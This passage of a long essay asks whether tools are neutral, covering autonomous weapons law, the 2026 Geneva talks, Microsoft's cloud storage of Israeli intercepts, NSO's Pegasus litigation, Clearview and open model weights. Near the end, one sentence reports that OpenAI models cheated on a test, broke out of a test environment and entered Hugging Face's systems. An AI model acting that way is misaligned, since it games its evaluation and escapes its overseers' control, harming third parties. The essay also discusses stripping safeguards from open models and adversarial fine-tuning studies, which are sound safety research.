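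Much of the gap would therefore close if armies used only weapons whose behaviour they can predict, in places where they know what the weapons will encounter. Sparrow's argument supports such limits better than it supports a ban on every autonomous weapon. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea raises his problem far less than a machine that hunts people in a town.

Cottier points to another difficulty, this one under European human rights law. After British soldiers shot suspected members of the IRA in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights faulted the planning of the operation but not the soldiers' actions, because they had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they needed to shoot. A machine has no honest beliefs, and the officer who activated it earlier could hardly have formed one about a person it had not yet found. Cottier therefore thinks a government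 probably could not use this defence if an autonomous weapon killed someone by mistake.

### How much control a commander has

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, questions the assumption that people set the aims and a tool carries them out. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog that does not express the organisation's own view, she says that much of the debate takes this "instrumentalist position". Her counterexample is the smartphone, which people bought to communicate and which changed what they pay attention to and expect of one another.

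Schwarz gives three reasons to expect something similar from AI in weapons. People who work with computers tend to accept the answer on the screen and stop looking for evidence against it. An AI system works only with what its makers can turn into data, and it is easier to label a chair or a cat than enmity. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they are fast, and that speed leaves people little time to intervene. Some ship defences detect, evaluate and attack a missile within seconds. If Schwarz is right, the causal claim fails here, because the weapon changes how its users make decisions.

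The argument applies equally to systems in which a person approves every strike. In its 2024 submission, the United States likewise says that an operator who reflexively presses a button exercises little judgment. Schmitt's examples show that people also err by misreading a machine's output. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was descending to attack, although the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. Requiring a person's approval therefore does not guarantee sound decisions, which depend on what that person can know and do.

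The ICRC argues for human control on the grounds that people have to decide whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, they must decide before activating it, because it then attacks without further human input. A commander must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible if the weapon attacks only warships, for ten minutes, in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, since a warship will still be a military target at the end of that time. It is much harder with lorries, because one that carries shells in the morning may be carrying bread by the afternoon. It is hardest with people, because a soldier who is a lawful target now may be wounded or surrendering a minute later.

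The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and any designed or used to attack people. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, for limited periods and in limited areas with no civilians present. It would also require human supervision wherever feasible. Anthropic's objection to using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare resembled the first ban because it concerned reliability.

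*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* objects that the ICRC expects too much of machines when it worries about surrender. The law protects a soldier who *clearly* expresses an intention to surrender, for instance by dropping a weapon and raising both hands. Machines can learn to recognise such gestures, and some already do. A pilot flying fast overhead may miss a wounded man whom an infantryman would see, and that does not make air attack illegal. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines can never respect surrender. It is less convincing for a person too badly injured to gesture, and it does not show that any particular weapon is reliable enough amid smoke and rubble.

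### Whether autonomy spares civilians

The best argument against a broad ban is that it might lead to more civilian deaths. In its 2024 submission, the United States warns that new bans could impede "smart" weapons and leave armies relying on "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk. Its 2017 paper gives the examples of munitions that deactivate themselves after use and guided bombs, which are less likely to hit the wrong building. It also describes automatic defences that destroy incoming shells, which can give a commander more time to decide how to respond when the alternative might be to fire back at once. In *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, the United States identifies such benefits from what armies already do.

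These are real benefits, but most of the examples involve weapons that hit objects or switch themselves off. They are weak evidence about machines that choose which people to kill, and the ICRC's proposal would still allow many of the weapons in those examples. Armies also might not use the safer weapon. The 2017 paper says its argument does not mean that states must use smart weapons whenever they have them. Schmitt reads the law more strictly, and says that an attacker must choose the available weapon that puts civilians at less risk if it offers a similar military advantage.

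Anyone who argues that autonomy spares civilians also accepts that weapons are not neutral in their effects. If the same commander with the same aims would kill fewer civilians with one weapon than with another, the causal claim is false, as it was for the calibre of guns in Boston. Once both sides accept this, they have to consider harmful effects too. Schmitt counts it as an advantage that an army can attack with little risk to its own soldiers. Cottier's resolution warns that governments may go to war more readily for the same reason. Both effects are plausible, and a weapon that kills fewer civilians in each battle could still kill more overall if it led to more battles.

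### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. The legal news service Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, counted 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The headline of its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts them all as supporters.

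*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal for a binding protocol was weakened over a week. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate the protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that was. Supporters then accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

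At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions.

The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Schwarz called the result a "damp squib".

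It would be a mistake to credit this outcome to the neutrality argument, because under the consensus rule either Russia or the United States could block a mandate without persuading anyone. Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and has said in the talks that states must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation also said that Moscow had not authorised agreement to negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The belief that existing law is sufficient resembles the regulatory claim, but people can hold it without thinking that weapons are neutral, as the American proposals on design show.

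The rule will still apply when the experts finish their work. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in 1997, when they negotiated their treaty outside the convention. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty.

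## Surveillance tools and the idea of dual use

Many products that are not weapons have both accepted and harmful uses, and these are usually called "dual use". In export law, the two uses are typically civilian and military. For example, a machine tool that cuts parts for washing machines may also cut parts for missiles. In wider debates, the phrase covers almost anything that people can use well or badly. A product can have two uses even if its maker designed it for the harmful one, so calling it dual-use is not the same as calling it neutral.

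Surveillance software may do exactly the same thing when detectives with a warrant read a kidnapper's messages and when a secret police force reads a journalist's, whereas slicing bread and stabbing someone are different uses of a knife. The two uses of the software differ in who the target is and what authority the user has. A designer therefore cannot easily build a tool that permits only the accepted use, the way microwave oven makers added a switch that stops the oven when the door opens. This helps the sellers' case, since no removable feature causes the abuse, but it also makes their choice of customers, and what they do for those customers after the sale, matter much more.

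Three kinds of product raise different problems. Cloud storage is a general tool that a customer may turn to surveillance. Spyware is made for surveillance, though it has lawful customers. People dispute whether anyone should have built a face database from photographs copied off the internet at all.

### Cloud storage for a million calls an hour

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure let the unit keep the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls it had held on its own servers. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's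 servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped officers plan air strikes in Gaza and find pretexts for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

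Nobody designed Azure for listening to phone calls, and banks and shops rent the same storage. Even so, the case counts against the causal claim if, as the sources said, military servers could not hold all the recordings, since tracking everyone requires somewhere to store the data. However, one source said buying servers would have cost much less than moving the data to Microsoft. If so, the unit might have built the archive without Azure, perhaps more slowly.

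Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, by interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. In May 2025, it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025). The recordings were on Microsoft's servers, but the company had promised not to look at customers' files there. Its lawyers kept that promise in a second review, which began in August. They examined accounts, internal documents and messages, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a letter to staff from the company's president, Brad Smith (2025). These records showed how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper reports. On 25 September,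 Microsoft said it had disabled some of the ministry's services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promise.

Microsoft could see how much storage and computing a customer used and what it was billed, but had agreed not to look at the data itself. Such an agreement is reasonable, because hospitals would not store patients' records with a company that read them, and a company that listened to intercepted calls to check how its service was being used would be spying on the same people again. A supplier of general storage can therefore be honestly unaware of much of what its customers store and why.

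Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. +972 Magazine reported that a team of Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200, at times daily, on a separate area of Azure built to the unit's needs. One intelligence source said executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of the surveillance. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, contains no finding on what those employees knew. The answer matters because the more a supplier shapes a service around one customer's needs, the weaker its claim to have supplied a general tool that the customer misused.

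The withdrawal probably did little to reduce the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first reports, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare notes that Israeli officials told local media they had backed up the data before losing access. Microsoft did end its own part in the surveillance, and in June 2026 it said it was also improving the checks it makes before signing national security contracts. That is the right stage to ask questions, because a cloud company can find out what a customer wants the storage for without opening any files.

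### Who operates Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes the spyware Pegasus and sells it to governments. Pegasus can secretly take over a phone and copy its contents. In a 2024 letter to a Thai court, NSO said that it "does not operate or utilize its products" and that its clients do so under contracts limiting them to lawful purposes such as fighting terrorism. NSO was making the responsibility claim, that only the users, in this case states, must answer for harm.

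WhatsApp tested that defence by suing NSO in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 phones and other devices. NSO first argued that it had only followed its customers' directions and that, because those customers were foreign governments, it shared their immunity. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a trial judge rejected both arguments in 2020, and an appeals court rejected the immunity claim in 2021.

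Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California then ruled on liability in *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024). WhatsApp uses one server to set up a connection between two users and another to carry their data. NSO had built a modified version of the WhatsApp program that sent specially made messages through these servers. The messages brought back details of the target phone's operating system and memory that the ordinary app cannot obtain, and NSO's program used them to install Pegasus. NSO argued that its messages had passed through the servers like any others, and that its clients, not NSO, had obtained the information. Hamilton thought the second argument failed because the federal anti-hacking law also covers people who conspire with a hacker. After WhatsApp closed the security hole, NSO redesigned Pegasus to escape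 detection, and Hamilton took this as proof of intent.

Hamilton did not need to decide exactly how NSO and its customers divided the work. The fullest account is in WhatsApp's own filings, which quote sworn testimony by people who worked for NSO or its American affiliate. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* reports that, according to the filings, a customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and "the rest is done automatically by the system". By this account, NSO obtained the WhatsApp accounts for the attacks and ran the servers that planted the spyware and delivered the stolen data. Yaron Shohat, later NSO's chief executive, called the installation "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of". NSO's spokesman insisted that only clients operate Pegasus and that the company cannot see the intelligence they gather.

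These accounts conflict less than they seem to. NSO can do most of the work of getting into a phone even if the customer chooses every target and NSO never sees a message.

### Damages, an injunction and an appeal

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. In October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation (MLex, *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case*, 2025). Courts may exceed that ratio for "particularly egregious" conduct, but Hamilton said there had "simply not yet been enough cases" of unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to put NSO's conduct in that class (quoted in Dawn, 2025). The reduction was therefore not a finding that NSO had done little wrong.

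The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business, which is hard to reconcile with its defence. A court order not to stab people would not reduce a knife maker's sales, because stabbing people is not part of its business. An order restricting what NSO itself could do to WhatsApp could threaten its business only if breaking into apps like WhatsApp was a large part of what its customers were paying for.

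NSO has appealed the liability finding, injunction and damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, and NSO was still filing briefs in August 2026. The order has been hard to enforce, which suggests that even when a company can be blamed more easily because it keeps operating its product, its violations can be hard to prove. WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts that it had linked to NSO's testing. She declined on 16 October 2026 because WhatsApp had withheld the details of how it made the link. WhatsApp worried that revealing its methods would help spyware makers avoid them, according to Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026).

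### Why continued work weakens the seller's defence

A knife maker's involvement ends with the sale, but a spyware maker has to keep updating its product because companies such as WhatsApp and Apple keep repairing the holes it relies on. After WhatsApp blocked the method used in May 2019, NSO developed another, called Erised. According to WhatsApp's filing, quoted in Security Affairs' *U.S. Court rules against NSO Group in WhatsApp spyware Lawsuit*, customers could use Erised until some time after May 2020, months after WhatsApp had sued. NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a year's licence to its WhatsApp methods. Customers on such terms are paying for continued access to other people's phones, which the seller has to maintain.

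This continuing work affects how much blame the seller bears. The seller decides to provide each new method after it has had a chance to hear of abuses. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had traced Pegasus to the phones of activists and others in many countries, including at least 30 people in Thailand in 2020 and 2021. A seller that runs the servers can also cut off a customer. And if the customer's attacks would stop working without the seller's engineers, the seller cannot say its contribution ended at the sale.

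A supplier is not guilty merely because it keeps running a service that criminals use. A telephone company carries burglars' calls just as it carries everyone else's, so it helps them plan a burglary only incidentally. NSO's engineers, by contrast, worked on the hacking itself. NSO's defenders can fairly add that some of its customers' targets were terrorists, and that a government has reason not to tell a private company whom it is investigating. That secrecy limits what NSO can know about any one target, but it is also a reason for NSO to be careful about which governments it serves.

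The California ruling barely addresses the moral question about targets. Hamilton found that NSO had wronged WhatsApp by misusing its servers and breaking its contract with the company. Her reasoning did not depend on whether the people under surveillance were journalists or murderers.

### A database of faces

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, chosen so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. When a police officer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the software finds the closest lists and shows the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from, which may give the officer a name within seconds.

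Clearview's co-founder Hoan Ton-That defended the company by saying that the photographs were already public, and that Google also collects what is on public websites. But Clearview also makes the photographs searchable by face. Someone who posts a holiday picture under a first name lets visitors to that page see it, whereas a Clearview customer can start with a photo of that person in the street and find the page. Police have used the service for the extremely good purpose of identifying abused children and their abusers. But the database includes billions of people, almost none of whom are crime suspects or victims.

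Clearview cannot argue, as spyware sellers can, that nobody suffers until a customer chooses a target. Critics object to its collection of faces, which comes before the first customer. European data protection authorities therefore fined the company itself. France, Italy and Greece each imposed €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has disputed that European law applies to it. Sweden's data protection authority had also fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service.

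Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping, meaning bulk copying, of facial images from the internet or security cameras. This closely matches what Clearview does. The ban applies regardless of who the customers are, so even a database meant only for finding lost children would violate it. It does not cover face recognition as such, and a police force that searches photographs it took of people under arrest is subject to other rules.

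This looks like a defeat for the regulatory claim that law should leave tools alone, but a defender of neutrality can reply that Clearview was the *user* of scraping software. Search engines and researchers also use such software to gather web pages, and the law has forbidden only one harmful use of it. That reply is sound, but it treats the maker of one tool as the user of another, so the defender can no longer say that makers bear no responsibility. A 2022 American settlement instead restricted who could use Clearview's database and left the database in existence. After the American Civil Liberties Union sued under an Illinois privacy law, Clearview agreed to stop offering the database to most private companies in the United States, but it could still sell to police in most of the country.

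### What counts as "specially designed"

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports is meant to separate spying tools from ordinary software by their design. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines explain that the product must have been developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses.

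If a European company made Pegasus, it would clearly meet the definition, while Azure would not. Software that searches recorded video for a particular face is harder to classify. A company in Lyon might sell such a program to supermarkets for finding shoplifters, and a foreign interior ministry might want it for identifying people who attended a protest.

The program analyses data from an information system, since the recordings are on networked computers. The surveillance is arguably covert, because protesters may notice the cameras but cannot know that an official will search for their faces a week later. Whether the program is specially designed for covert surveillance is harder to decide. A program made for shops does not meet that condition just because one buyer plans to use it that way. But suppose the company then produces a version that compares every face in a crowd with a national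 register of identity cards, and demonstrates it to interior ministries with film of marches. Surveillance looks like the main purpose of that version, even if the part that compares faces is identical to the one in the supermarkets.

So the definition can treat two products that share most of their code differently, based on their plans, features and sales material. This approach has the advantage of leaving most software exports alone, but it misses general products that a customer uses for surveillance on a huge scale, as Unit 8200 reportedly did with cloud storage. It also gives companies a reason to describe their products vaguely.

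An item that meets the definition can still be sold legally. If it is not already on the EU's control list, the exporter needs a licence when the authorities warn that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter whose own checks show that the item is intended for such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule therefore depends on both the tool and its use, since the product's design determines whether the rule applies and its expected use determines whether a particular sale needs a licence.

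### Faces that software gets wrong

Unequal error rates in facial recognition challenge the claim that tools are neutral, even when the customers are responsible and nobody intends harm. A police officer who uses a program the same way on everybody may still put some groups at greater risk, because the program makes more mistakes about their faces.

The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested whether three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, could tell men from women in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time. People sometimes misquote the study as a test of recognising individuals. Its figures are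 also out of date. When researchers repeated the test the following year, all three companies had sharply cut their errors on darker-skinned women, Microsoft's from 20.8% to 1.5%. The makers could therefore largely fix the gap once outsiders had measured it.

The main tests of programs that recognise individual faces come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They measure two kinds of error. In a false match, the program treats two different people as the same person, which may send the police after an innocent one. In a false non-match, it fails to match two pictures of the same person. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were generally higher for women than for men, and in many algorithms higher for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones.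 Several algorithms from Chinese companies did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training pictures matters. False non-match rates varied much less between groups.

NIST has kept testing new algorithms since then. Overall accuracy has improved greatly, and the best programs now seldom miss a person whose clear photograph is in the database. But many algorithms still falsely match women from West Africa with one another far more often than they do men from Eastern Europe. Algorithms differ enough that a careful buyer can avoid the worst ones, so a police force that ignores the published results shares the blame for the mistakes that follow.

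Even if a company makes face recognition errors rare and equal across groups, the number of people wrongly flagged can rise as police use the technology more. In the introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a journal, Ben Green criticises technology ethics as people now practise it for "a myopic focus on individual engineers and technology design", and face recognition shows why that focus can be a problem. Suppose a program wrongly flags one innocent person in every 1,000 searches, and police run 100,000 searches a year. It flags 100 innocent people a year. Engineers then reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, and the police are impressed enough to connect the program to street cameras and run ten million searches a year. It now flags 1,000 innocent people a year.

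Removing every error would not satisfy a person who objects to being identified at all. For somebody going to a protest, a clinic or a meeting with a journalist, a program that never makes a mistake is more dangerous than one that often does. Better accuracy answers the complaint that the tool treats people unequally, but it also makes the tool more useful for mass surveillance and more attractive to the governments that want it.

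## Open model weights and the loss of the maker's control

NSO can cut off a customer, and Microsoft could disable services it ran for the Israeli defence ministry. A company that publishes an AI model's weights gives up that power, because anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall the copies.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes five differences between open models and closed ones, whose weights the developer does not release. More people can get an open model, they can alter it more freely, and they can run it on their own computers, so a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to an AI company. The developer cannot take the model back, and it cannot monitor or moderate its use. People can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

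The largest open models are still too big for most people to run. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Even at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it didn't have enough computers to meet demand. But any company with enough machines can now run K3 and rent it to everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues note that such hosts know which models their customers use, so a developer might persuade them to do some of the monitoring it can no longer do.

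Nobody can fairly blame the developer of an open model for failing to cut off a user it cannot see. But the developer knows beforehand that it will lose control of the model, so any precautions it owes to the people it might hurt have to come before the release.

### The case for publishing

*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reported growing speculation in July 2026 that the Trump administration would restrict open models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter describes open models as general infrastructure, like the open-source software that supports most of the internet, and the uses it describes are mostly ordinary work in factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. The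 signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. They also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is close to the regulatory claim.

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, came closer to the full neutrality argument in a statement quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company said that open models can be misused "like any powerful technology", and that the risks "are not unique to open systems".

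Adding the responsibility claim to this argument would put the blame only on the person who adapts or misuses the model. The letter doesn't make that claim. Kapoor and colleagues say that nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. They ask developers to state which precautions they have taken and which they are leaving to others. Otherwise a company that builds a product on an open model may assume that the developer tested it for some danger, while the developer assumes that the company will.

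Some of the best arguments for openness do not depend on the claim that tools are neutral. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people can change an open model to suit themselves. This difference matters only if models carry their makers' judgments, as the portraits of political figures suggest they do. Scientists also need models that stay available, because they cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model that its developer has retired. Few organisations can train a large model themselves. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing alone for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

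Dario Amodei replied to the letter for Anthropic, which had not signed it. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a good objection to the comparison with open-source software, because nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus in the days it can take to repair a flaw on millions of computers.

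Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) sell chips or computing, or build products on models that others give away. OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, were not among the 25 names on Nvidia's launch version, but they signed within days.

### How to measure marginal risk

The claim that bad actors have other means is one that people can test. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available means. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

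1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applies the steps to fake sexual images of real people and to the automated search for security flaws in software, and reaches opposite conclusions about the two.

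The people who make fake sexual images are mostly individuals and online groups, and they target people they know or public figures. Before open models existed, they could use Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used an older technique to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Social networks can take such pictures down, and a nonprofit helps them coordinate. Open models still added a lot to what these people could do, because they could adapt a model to depict a particular person and share the adapted version with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can stop their spread, although platforms can still act against the adapted versions and the pictures. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk is considerable, and that already published models will keep causing harm even if future ones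 have excellent safeguards.

Everyone from lone hackers to governments has long been able to search software for flaws automatically, for instance with programs that feed other programs unusual input until they fail. Defenders use the same tools, and companies pay outsiders to report what they find. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in automating the search with open models. Closed models were not clearly safer, because their developers would struggle to tell whether a user looking for flaws was an attacker or a defender. New models could also help defenders search more thoroughly. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, provided that defenders kept better access to the best tools and that improving models did not shift the advantage to attackers.

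That last condition needs rechecking. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models, while trying to cheat on a test, broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Those models were not open, but strong open models may follow closed ones within months. A 2024 finding of low marginal risk is therefore poor evidence about a model released today.

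How much risk an open model adds also depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and Grok's images of digitally undressed people came from a service that xAI ran itself. An open image model may have posed little extra risk compared with Grok before xAI added safeguards. But its developer could not have added the same safeguards to copies people already had.

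Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly completed some of the framework's steps. They note that this does not make the studies wrong, but the studies alone do not show whether open models add to the risk. The framework gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A baseline that rises

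Each release adds to what people can already do, which makes the next release look safer. Suppose every new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, an increase everyone agrees is too small to worry about. After ten releases, attackers have a model 63% more useful than the one they started with, although each developer could truthfully say that it had added little. By then, bad actors have other means largely because earlier developers supplied them.

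A developer can reply that withholding a model achieves little when similar models are already on thousands of computers. That prediction is often right, but it does less to remove blame. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a knife to a would-be murderer is not excused because the shop next door would have sold him one. The developer of an open model has a better defense than the shopkeeper, because it usually knows of no particular attacker. Even so, the availability of other models bears mainly on whether withholding one would prevent harm, and anyone who cites it to escape responsibility needs a further reason.

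One remedy is for developers to set a fixed limit on how dangerous a model can be, as well as assessing how much danger it adds. Another is to keep evaluating the model after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a comparison made on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because other people can weaken a model's protections through further training. It proposes specifying in advance which events would trigger a new evaluation, and says most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what already exists. A new evaluation can warn people and help them prepare, but the developer can't recall the released weights.

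Because a developer cannot take back published weights, it has a reason to wait if it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. It can offer the model as a closed service for six months, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights if nothing serious happens. Researchers and small companies go without the weights in the meantime, so waiting is not worthwhile for a model that is plainly too weak to be dangerous.

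### Leaving knowledge out

A developer who loses control of a model still chose how to train it. Developers usually let a model learn dangerous facts and then train it to refuse requests for them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning those facts in the first place.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which checked their content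 and let roughly half of them back in. This two-stage filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a separate test, they had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as chance, and the researchers saw no decline in the models' knowledge of unrelated subjects.

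The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Those later safeguards also weakened quickly when the models were trained on unrelated Wikipedia articles, so a company adapting a model for its own work might remove them by accident. Training on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

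Filtering has clear limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment and skill. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and fairly weak. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving.

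*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by combining filtering with training that actively made a model worse at an unwanted subject, in this case medicine. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, a one-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much later medical text as a model that had only been filtered. This resistance also limits legitimate uses, since a model that resists learning medicine would be a poor choice for a clinic.

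Makers of biological models already use filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests how well such gaps survive later training, which nobody had established. It cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering removes more of a language model's ability in the filtered subject as the model gets larger. The finding is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many.

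These experiments are evidence against the idea that an open model's character depends only on the person who adapts it. Two open models could write essays equally well but differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon, because of what their developers left out.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss in August 2025. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but testing only that version would have shown little about what other people could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore imitated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They did not publish these versions.

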